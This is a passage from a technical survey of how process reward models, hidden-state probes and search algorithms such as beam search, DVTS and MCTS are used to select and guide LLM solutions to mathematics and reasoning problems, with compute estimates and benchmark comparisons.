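Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds only 0.024% to the computation when both it and the policy have 1.5B parameters. They count one token per block, but the value model has to process all 4,096 tokens in a block to score it. By their formula for the policy, a 1.5B model needs about 49 trillion operations to process a solution of 16,384 tokens, as many as the policy needs to generate it. The value model therefore roughly doubles the computation for the 1.5B policy and adds about 11% for the 14B one. A 7B PRM would need more than four times as many operations to process the solution as the 1.5B policy needs to generate it.

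A network can still process existing text faster than it can generate new text, because it processes a whole block in parallel but generates one token at a time. Search also shortened the solutions by 12%, to an average of 11,219 tokens. Even so, a search with 256 generations and a value model as large as the policy uses about as much arithmetic as a plain vote over more than 450 solutions. Small classifiers that use the policy's hidden states avoid most of the value model's added arithmetic because they don't process the text a second time.

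### PRMs that write out their checks

The PRMs so far produce a score directly. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then gives a verdict, and its score is the probability of the word "Yes" in that verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe the final calculation as

r = exp(q_yes) / [exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no)],

where q_yes and q_no are the model's raw scores for the two words after it has read its own critique.

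GenPRM, which scored far better than self-certainty in Ghimire and colleagues' comparison, also writes a short Python program to check the step, runs it and uses the result. For the false line in the fraction problem, the program would expand 2(3x − 7) and return 6x − 14. Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on 23,000 examples from MATH, with critiques written by a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They discarded about half of the candidate solutions because the rollout labels did not match a judge's verdicts.

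A generative PRM can use more computation on a hard judgement. GenPRM can write several independent critiques and average their scores. With this averaging, its 7B version beat the 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench, and its 1.5B version beat GPT-4o. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) extends a single critique by adding phrases such as "Let me double check", for up to four rounds. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models typically beat direct scorers built on the same base model when used for selection or search, and that models that reason better also tend to judge better.

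The extra accuracy requires much more text. In a search that scores 16 candidate steps in each of ten rounds, with 50 tokens per step and 300 per critique, the policy writes 8,000 tokens and the PRM writes 48,000, or 192,000 with four critiques per step. A plain vote could use those 192,000 tokens for several hundred more complete solutions, so a fair comparison has to give it the same number of tokens.

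A search can make fewer PRM calls by checking only the candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, treats this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses the most informative next test. It looks for the best K candidate solutions and uses what it learns about one step to assess related steps in other candidates. In tests on three mathematics benchmarks, with two open-weight policies and two generative PRMs, it matched the accuracy of checking every step of every candidate. It needed 4.6 times fewer PRM calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods. Those methods already skip some checks, so these figures don't measure the reduction relative to checking everything.

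A test that takes less compute can also run before the value model. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), on scientific reasoning, uses a symbolic checker to reject invalid steps before a PRM scores the rest. If the checker rejects 30% of the candidates, the PRM has 30% fewer to score. This helps only where a program can recognise an invalid step, and the reduction is calculated rather than measured as running time.

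### Finding wrong steps outside school mathematics

Results on ProcessBench have improved since the comparison of label sources, but good labels still matter. In the September 2026 paper *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest model overall, although the new method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH part. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without step labels by distilling a language model's ability to evaluate solutions. The PRMBench benchmark tests a wider range of properties, but its problems come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from that test.

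A high score on such benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful in search. In Wang and colleagues' search experiments, the Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, even though Math-Shepherd's labels had produced the worst error detector in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The difference was less than two problems, so it shows only that the better error detector had no clear advantage. Liu and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may not match performance in selection or search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that under heavy search, both value scorers and correctness scorers eventually do worse than repeated sampling.

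There is less evidence outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 234 questions from mathematics competitions and recent American exams in calculus, chemistry and physics. When the PRM chose among 100 solutions, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. In chemistry the figures were 80.0% and 71.7%. The questions were new but still fairly similar to the training problems, with short solutions and definite answers.

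*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests how well models find errors in 100 synthetic symbolic reasoning solutions of seven to ten steps each. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but located the first error in only 82.5% of the solutions. Locating the first error is harder because a single false alarm on an earlier step makes the answer wrong. A PRM trained on 20,000 of these symbolic examples reached an average F1 of 19.2 on ProcessBench, up from 4.1 for the base model, so the skill transferred only weakly to mathematics.

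*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies how to write tests that expose bugs in code. A computer can run these tests, so rollouts can supply step labels much as they do in mathematics. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%.

Labels are less certain when the model has to look up information and combine it. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for answering questions with a search engine, using QwQ-32B as the judge. In a sample of 50 solutions, the research team agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels. They also measured how well the labels agreed with a frontier model's, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search queries, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether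 a thought added useful new information. The last figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but it suggests that DeepSeek's difficulty in judging intermediate steps persists outside mathematics, even with much stronger judges.

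## Reading correctness from the model's hidden states

Unlike internal signals, external value models learn from correctness labels and process the solution with a second language model. Testing a probe can show which difference matters. A probe is a small network that learns from correctness labels but takes the policy's own activations as input. If probes can score partial solutions as well as PRMs do, a search may need labels but not a second large model.

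### What a confidence score leaves out

For each token, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, that each layer updates in turn. In Qwen3-1.7B, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The full set of next-token probabilities keeps most of the information in the last hidden state, but a confidence score loses much of it by reducing those probabilities to one number. Suppose the policy gives "=" a probability of 0.9 at two points in a solution. The other 0.1 goes to "+" at the first point and to "Wait", a word that often opens a correction, at the second. Entropy is 0.325 both times because it ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. A probe could learn from labelled examples whether the second pattern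 tends to precede a wrong answer. Earlier layers may also hold information that never affects the next token.

The activations may still not indicate correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. If a policy has learned a false formula, its activations may contain nothing that marks the formula as false. In that paper's tests, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the strongest baseline. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which models encoded the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

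### The Hidden-State Reward Model

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a probe to choose among finished solutions. Their Hidden-State Reward Model works as follows:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each training problem from the policy, and label each one by its final answer.
2. Split each solution into steps at blank lines and similar breaks, and save the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each break.
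3. Compress each saved vector to 256 numbers, and pass the sequence through a two-layer Transformer encoder, which combines information across the steps.
4. Average the encoder's outputs and convert the average to a single score s.

The probe has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the policy, whose own weights stay fixed. For each problem with a set P of correct solutions and a set N of wrong ones, training minimises

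L = (1 / |P||N|) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

where i runs over P and j over N. A pair contributes 0.13 if the correct solution leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the correct solution trails by 2. Adding a constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't change the loss. The score therefore ranks solutions to the same problem but isn't a probability, so it can't serve as an estimate of value or be compared with a fixed cut-off.

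Li and Zhu tested the probe on four mathematics benchmarks, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 14B, with thinking mode off. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the probe matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the text when choosing among eight solutions. The probe nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K, but the PRM did better on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

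A control experiment compared the two kinds of input on the 1.7B model's GSM8K solutions. AUROC here is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong solution to the same problem.

| Input to the scorer | Parameters | Accuracy, best of 8 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 2.56M | 82.2% | 0.52 |
| Hidden states at the ends of steps | 2.12M | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| The same, from the last four layers | 3.69M | 86.9% | 0.72 |
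| Text and hidden states | 4.77M | 86.2% | 0.71 |

The text scorer ranked solutions almost at random, so labels alone were clearly not enough. But the scorer started from random weights and had to learn to process mathematics from solutions to 500 problems, while the hidden states came from a model that could already do this. The result may therefore reflect the benefit of pretraining more than anything special about the policy's own activations.

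Li and Zhu's probe had only a small advantage over untrained scores such as log-probability, entropy and length. It beat the best of these scores in 12 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. This comparison favours the untrained scores, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results. However, their baselines don't include majority voting, which self-certainty failed to beat when used to pick a single solution.

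### One-Token Verification

The Hidden-State Reward Model takes a short summary of each step as input. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the scorer access to everything the policy stores about the text so far. While generating text, a language model caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. (This "value" is unrelated to the value of a partial solution.) To score a partial solution, the program appends a special token and runs the policy for that one position. The special token draws on the whole cache, and a small network converts its final hidden state to a score between 0 and 1.

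Training adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to the policy's weights that takes effect only at the special token, so ordinary generation is unaffected. The scorer is the policy itself, lightly retrained as a verifier, and each check takes about as much computation as writing one token. A simpler probe, with only the small output network trained, gave less accurate votes.

The training labels require only final answers. If a solution has T tokens and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label at token t is

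c_t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t/T.

In a solution of 1,000 tokens, the label at token 200 is 0.6 if the answer turns out correct and 0.4 if it doesn't. The gap widens until the labels are 1 and 0 at the last token.

Zhuang and colleagues show that a perfectly trained scorer would learn the value V if every label were y, but that the ramp in these labels makes its score depend on length too. If all continuations give the same total length T, the ideal score is 0.5 + (V − 0.5) · t/T.

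This can put partial solutions in the wrong order. After 1,000 tokens, a partial solution with a value of 0.6 and a final length of 10,000 tokens scores 0.51, while one with a value of 0.55 and a final length of 2,000 scores 0.525. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as a preference for shorter correct solutions. On hard problems, the preference can reverse. At the same point, a partial solution with a value of 0.2 and a final length of 10,000 tokens scores 0.47, while one with a value of 0.4 and a final length of 2,000 scores 0.45. The choice of label made little difference to accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, a weighted vote on AIME 2024 scored 83.3% with the ramp and 81.4% with constant labels.

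The next table shows accuracy in percent for votes over 128 solutions. The last three columns show accuracy after discarding the lowest-scoring half of the solutions and weighting the remaining votes.

| Policy and benchmark | One solution | Majority vote | DeepConf | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | One-Token Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
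| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 46.8 | 49.6 |

One-Token Verification did best in every row, and it also beat the five other scorers in the comparison. It led the best competitor by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

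Zhuang and colleagues also plotted how the scores changed over the course of 32 solutions to each of three AIME 2024 problems. The scorer's average rose in solutions that ended correctly and stayed low in the others. With DeepConf and the PRMs, the curves for the two groups overlapped heavily. Labels that start at 0.5 and move apart encourage the scorer to separate the groups, but it still had to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

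A more demanding test used the scores to drop solutions before they were complete. One schedule starts with 128 solutions and drops the lower-scoring half every 300 tokens, leaving one after 2,100 tokens and cutting total generation by nearly 90%. Another drops the lowest-scoring solution every 10 tokens, and a third keeps only the highest-scoring one at token 600. Across the three schedules, two policies and two years of AIME, average accuracy was 54.1% with One-Token Verification, between 48.9% and 50.1% with the four PRMs, and 47.9% with DeepConf. Picking a solution at random would have given 48.8%, so early confidence did not help and the PRMs helped only slightly. One-Token Verification added about five points, though a PRM beat it in half of the 12 comparisons.

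### ReProbe against full process reward models

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a probe against PRMs inside a search. The probe has under 10 million parameters and scores one step at a time. It processes the activations for every token in the step with a one-layer Transformer, averages the results and outputs a probability that the step is correct. One version reads hidden states from all the policy's layers. Another reads the scores of the most likely next tokens and the attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the five before it.

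To train the probe, Ni and colleagues sampled about 32,000 solutions to problems from PRM800K. A language model given the reference answer then labelled each step as correct or incorrect. This model was DeepSeek-R1 in one setting and the policy itself in the other. Ni and colleagues call the second setting self-supervised, but it still depends on reference answers. Because the probe is trained on labels of step correctness, it doesn't directly estimate value.

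Ni and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. They measured how well each scorer found wrong steps, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. They then ran beam search with five partial solutions and five candidate next steps for each. "Other" covers planning tasks and general-knowledge questions, which were not in any probe's training data.

| Scorer | Finding errors, mathematics | Finding errors, other | Beam search accuracy, mathematics | Beam search accuracy, other |
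|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.129 | 0.368 | – | – |
| Probability of the step's text | 0.174 | 0.418 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 92.4% | 54.4% |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 0.500 | 0.594 | 88.5% | 59.0% |
| Probe, attention and token scores, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| Probe, hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 90.7% | 60.0% |
| Probe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 93.7% | 63.7% |

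The PRMs were slightly better than the probes at finding errors in mathematics but worse in other areas. In beam search, the best probe beat both PRMs in each group. It also scored 500 MATH solutions in 13 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Most of the improvement over untrained scores did not require hidden states. Averaged over all eight datasets, the error-finding score was 0.326 for the best untrained signal, 0.559 for the probe that read attention and token scores, and 0.604 for the best hidden-state probe. This is the best evidence that training a scorer on correctness matters more than which of the policy's numbers it reads, although attention weights are also internal to the model.

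The search results are less clear when broken down by benchmark. On MATH, beam search scored between 82% and 90% with every probe and PRM, below the 92.4% the paper lists for a single solution without search. The mathematics average was high mainly because of ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs, where a single solution scored 74% and the best probe reached 96%. Ni and colleagues also left untrained signals such as confidence out of the search because these signals had done poorly at finding errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probe would have improved on confidence.

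With thinking mode on, the advantage disappeared. Ni and colleagues trained another probe for Qwen3-1.7B, treating each sentence as a step, and used it to choose among ten finished solutions. Average accuracy was 60.6%, the same as for choosing the most probable solution, while the best PRM reached 63.0%. Choosing with the probe was more accurate than choosing by probability on mathematics (68.4% to 64.2%) but less accurate on general-knowledge questions (48.9% to 55.3%). On ScienceQA, the probe's choices were 45.9% accurate, below the 48.3% from generating a single solution.

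### How much the activations add

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed the model's stated confidence in all three domains it tested. The probes' lead over other output-based scores is smaller or absent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that probes initially matched or beat such scores, but adjusting the scores to match observed accuracy with a simple correction largely closed the gap. On programming problems, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.677 for a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.703 for log-probability.

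A probe that only recognises hard questions will predict failure fairly well but won't help a search rank answers to one question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested for this with a 2.6B model that passes each token through its layers four times. On synthetic logic questions, a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

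Difficulty was only part of the explanation. In 73 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. This supports the view that a capable pretrained model can get much of the information from the text. The practical advantage of a probe is then that it uses hidden states the policy has already computed.

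### Scoring a solution before it ends

A probe that recognises failed solutions may still be unreliable on unfinished ones. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. They used rollouts to sort wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems into three groups: those that had almost no chance from the start, those that became unrecoverable partway through, and those that could still have reached the right answer at every point tested.

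The first probe, trained on final answers, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. This was only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the solution contains checks or retractions. For the 8B model, the probe classed 81% of the solutions that became unrecoverable partway as correct (a final score of at least 0.5), compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable. The opposite pattern would be useful for search, which should abandon unrecoverable solutions and continue recoverable ones.

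The final-answer probe scored a random unrecoverable solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. A probe that used the same hidden states but was trained on rollout results did so 40% of the time, so it tended to score the recoverable solution higher. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

Finding the step that ruined a solution was harder still. No single probe did better than a rule that always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. A probe trained to estimate value had a larger average error than always guessing zero, though that baseline is hard to beat because the rollout estimates are often exactly zero in failed solutions. The labels were also noisy, with only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point. For about half of the solutions, the program took the final step's activations from an earlier step.

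Li and Zhu found a similar difficulty when they turned on thinking mode for MATH problems. With Qwen3-4B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.88 when it read only the answer written after the thinking, but 0.67 when it read the entire solution. They suggest that activations during thinking may reflect a wrong idea that the model later corrects. A search has to choose among partial solutions while the model is still thinking.

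### One policy, one kind of access

The three main methods tested different parts of what a search would require:

| | Hidden-State Reward Model | One-Token Verification | ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring unfinished solutions | No | Dropping solutions early | Beam search, thinking mode off |
| New problems of another kind | Harder mathematics only | Mathematics only | Planning and general knowledge |
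| More than one model family | Qwen and Llama, trained separately | Qwen, Llama and Mistral, trained separately | Qwen and Phi, trained separately |

None of them moved a trained probe from one policy to another. Ni and colleagues state that this isn't directly possible, because each model has its own internal representation. A PRM reads text, so it can score any policy's solutions, though less accurately for unfamiliar policies. A probe needs retraining for every new policy, but this takes little computation. Training ReProbe's hidden-state version took about four hours on one Nvidia GH200. Labelling the steps may cost more. The paper gives two figures for this cost, about $200 and more than $2,000.

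Probes need access to the model's hidden states, which many users do not have. Smirnov and colleagues note that most providers return only the generated text, and that some also return token probabilities. Even with vLLM, they had to write their own code to extract hidden states during generation. One-Token Verification also requires adding an adapter to the model. Therefore, only those who run the policy themselves, including the company that made it, can use these methods.

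## How search algorithms spend samples and compound scoring errors

PRMs, value models and probes all make mistakes, and the search algorithm determines how much each mistake affects the result. If a search keeps only one partial solution, a single bad score can prevent it from reaching a correct answer. Keeping several partial solutions, or going back to an earlier point, gives the search more chances to reach one, but uses samples that could have gone to the most promising candidate.

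### Four ways to use a score

Suppose a search can afford 16 candidate steps per round.

Greedy step selection keeps only the highest-scoring step and samples the next 16 candidates from it. If that step contains a misreading of the question, every later candidate builds on the misreading. The search can then reach the correct answer only if the policy corrects the mistake in a later step.

Beam search, with N = 16 and M = 4 as in the earlier example, keeps the best four candidates, so it can still succeed after a bad score if at least one of the four is a good partial solution. However, candidates from the same parent often resemble each other and get similar scores. If a misread line and all four of its continuations score about 0.9, and no other candidate scores above 0.7, the next round keeps only those four continuations, and the search is no safer than greedy selection.

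Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which Beeching, Tunstall and Rush introduced at Hugging Face, splits the same budget into separate beams. With four beams, each samples four next steps and keeps the best one, so the misread line spoils only one beam. Guided by Gut uses the same layout and scores steps by confidence. But DVTS can't move samples from a failing beam to a better one, so if only one of the four is on the right track, it still gets only a quarter of the samples.

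Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the whole tree and can return to any point in it. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, each time choosing the child with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus.
2. Expansion: sample a new step from the partial solution at the end of this path.
3. Evaluation: score the new partial solution with a value model or a rollout.
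4. Backup: add the new score to the average of every partial solution on the path back to the question.

The usual bonus is c√(ln N / n), where N counts visits to the parent, n counts visits to the child, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c = 0.5, one child has an average score of 0.8 after ten visits, and another has 0.5 after two. Adding the bonus to each average gives 1.05 and 1.06, so the search visits the second child next, despite its much lower average.

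In MCTS, a single bad score wastes some visits but doesn't remove the alternatives. Recovery still depends on later scores being more accurate. If the value model overrates both a misreading of the problem and everything that follows from it, that branch's average score stays high and the search keeps returning to it.

Snell and colleagues tested a simpler method, lookahead search. It extends each candidate by up to three further steps, always taking the most likely token, and ranks the candidate by the PRM's score at the end of the extension. Looking ahead k steps uses k + 1 times as many samples, and at equal budgets lookahead search generally did worse than both beam search and best-of-N. Snell and colleagues regard it as representative of how MCTS would work at answer time. But unlike MCTS, it can't return to a discarded step, so the result is weak evidence about the value of doing so.

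*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the simpler strategies using five small Llama and Qwen policies and three PRMs. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over the policies and over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 61.4 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
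| Skywork 1.5B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.7 | 68.8 | 71.0 |

Choosing among partial solutions worked worse than choosing among finished ones with the Math-Shepherd PRM, but better for most policies with the other two PRMs. Even with those two, best-of-N beat beam search for the strongest policy, Qwen2.5-7B. DVTS beat ordinary beam search in all 15 combinations of policy and PRM, by two points on average, so keeping the beams separate was worth the samples it used.

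### Width, depth and difficulty

The choice between trying more alternatives and developing existing ones further depends partly on the problem. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions per question from PaLM 2-S* and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the policy's success rate. They then compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets from 4 to 256.

On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. The proposed explanation is that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy questions correctly, so stronger selection mostly amplifies irrelevant features that the PRM happens to reward. Beam search selected some solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps and others that were only one or two steps long.

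Choosing the best strategy for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-N while using 16 samples instead of 64. Those totals exclude the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the PRM's scores instead of the correct answers gave similar groups but still needed those 2,048 samples.

Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole answers. They fine-tuned a model to revise its previous attempts and gave it 128 generations to divide between fresh attempts and revisions. The model did best on easy questions when it used all the generations in one chain of revisions, but harder questions required a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision unless a vote or a verifier chose among the versions.

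These patterns come from a 2024 study of a single base model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that the best strategy on MATH and AIME problems depends strongly on the policy and the PRM, as well as on problem difficulty.

The search can also adjust its width as results come in. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces AB-MCTS, a form of MCTS in which each node is a complete answer. From any point in the tree, the program can request a new answer or refine an existing one using feedback such as failed tests. It keeps a probability distribution over the score each option would give, draws one random value from each distribution, and follows the option with the highest draw.

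In one version, the distribution after scores r_1 to r_n is a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 + Σr and 0.5 + Σ(1 − r). If three fresh programs pass 80%, 0% and 20% of the public tests, the mean for another fresh program is 0.375. If two refinements then pass 90% and 80%, the mean for refining again is 0.73. The value drawn for refinement will usually be higher, but both distributions are still wide, so the algorithm still tries a fresh program occasionally.

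In competitive programming, AB-MCTS with GPT-4o solved more problems than repeated sampling at most budgets up to 128 calls. It also beat MCTS with a fixed width of five. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly up to 64 calls, after which AB-MCTS did better. It also generally did better on three machine-learning competitions, although one of its two versions scored slightly worse than repeated sampling on one of them. Misaki and colleagues report results by budget and not by difficulty, so it is unclear whether the search used more width on harder problems. Their scores came from running the programs, which avoids most of the errors of a learned value model.

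### The arithmetic of pruning

Here, a partial solution is valid if the policy can still reach the correct answer from it. If a beam search has a 5% chance at each step of discarding every valid partial solution, the chance that at least one survives 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls with longer solutions or a less accurate scorer.

| Chance of losing every valid path per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
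|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

Repeated sampling discards no partial solutions. If each independent solution has a 10% chance of being correct, 16 of them contain at least one correct solution 81% of the time. To match that over 20 steps, the beam search could have only about a 1% chance of losing every valid path at each step.

The search, which survives 36% of the time, still has the advantage when samples are scarce. One independent solution succeeds 10% of the time, and four give 34% coverage. A fifth raises coverage to 41%. If the policy succeeded on only 1% of its attempts, repeated sampling would need 45 solutions to overtake the same 36% survival rate. But the 5% figure probably wouldn't hold on such a problem, because valid candidates would be rarer and easier to lose.

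Separate beams reduce the risk only if they fail independently. Suppose each of four narrow beams loses its valid path at 10% of steps, twice the rate of the wide beam. Each then has a 12% chance of keeping a valid path through 20 steps. If their errors were independent, at least one would do so 40% of the time, slightly more often than the wide beam. In practice, one scorer ranks the candidates in all four beams, so a consistent scoring error can eliminate the valid path from every beam.

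### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang measured this trade-off in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies and guided each with two scorers in separate runs: an outcome value model, trained to predict value from the final answers of 50 to 100 sampled solutions per problem, and a process reward model (PRM), trained on the Math-Shepherd data. They tested on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. In two further settings, they held out one difficulty level of MATH from training and tested on that level.

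The study's beam search sampled eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as many steps per finished solution as repeated sampling did. The study compared the coverage of the two methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, from 1 to 32. A comparison at equal computation would be less favourable to beam search.

With one finished solution, search guided by the PRM raised coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 points for both policies. By 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken the search, and at 32 it led by about five points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

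The next table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B at each difficulty level. Level 5 is the hardest in MATH, and the last two rows are the levels missing from training.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
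| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, out of distribution | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, out of distribution | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, the search helped most at levels 2 to 4, much as Snell and colleagues found for problems of medium difficulty. With 32 solutions, it hurt at every level. When the value model guided the search, the harm grew steadily with difficulty and was larger when the level was out of distribution. The PRM did more harm than the value model throughout, and Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in its training data contributed.

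They then examined why searches with the value model failed when the policy wrote 64 candidates at each step and the value model kept 8. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the policy wrote no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if the policy wrote at least one but the value model kept none. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures across the six settings.

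The exact percentages depend on a loose definition of validity, which requires only one success in 16 rollouts. A candidate with a value of only 0.05 has a 56% chance of meeting it, so in some selection failures the discarded candidate was valid only by luck. Still, the gap is wide enough that selection is probably the main cause. Increasing the number of candidates while keeping eight survivors didn't help either, and sometimes lowered coverage. At the first step, larger sets of candidates included a valid one for more problems, but the value model often failed to keep it.

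Choosing candidates almost at random worked better than keeping the eight that the value model scored highest. Yu and colleagues drew eight candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/10). For scores between 0 and 1, this makes the highest-scoring candidate at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest-scoring one. This method kept a valid candidate more often than the value model's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each of the out-of-distribution settings, probably because the top eight resemble each other and share the same mistake. If 10% of the candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one about 57% of the time.

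A nearly random choice doesn't raise the average value of the survivors, though, and coverage doesn't reflect this. Coverage also overstates how useful repeated sampling is when nothing can pick out the correct answer. With the 16 independent solutions and their 81% coverage, one chosen at random is still right only 10% of the time, and a majority vote fails if the wrong answers agree. If the beam search keeps a valid path 36% of the time, and half of its finished solutions are correct when it does, one chosen at random is right 18% of the time, despite much lower coverage.

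Yu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy, and that the two are equal only with a perfect checker, as in theorem proving. Their result therefore matters most for proofs and for code with good tests. On other problems, guided search may have a smaller disadvantage or none. But Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the selected answer and still found beam search less accurate than best-of-N at large budgets.

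### When the value model is unsure of its own score

If most searches fail because of bad scores, it would help to know which scores to distrust. Song and colleagues estimate this with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network and is normally used only during training. If dropout stays on afterwards, each pass over the same text gives a slightly different score, and the spread of those scores is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

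The spread between dropout passes should be large where the training data provide little information about the right score, as with out-of-distribution text. The value itself reflects a different uncertainty, about whether the solution will succeed. If half of a partial solution's continuations fail, even a perfect value model would give it 0.5.

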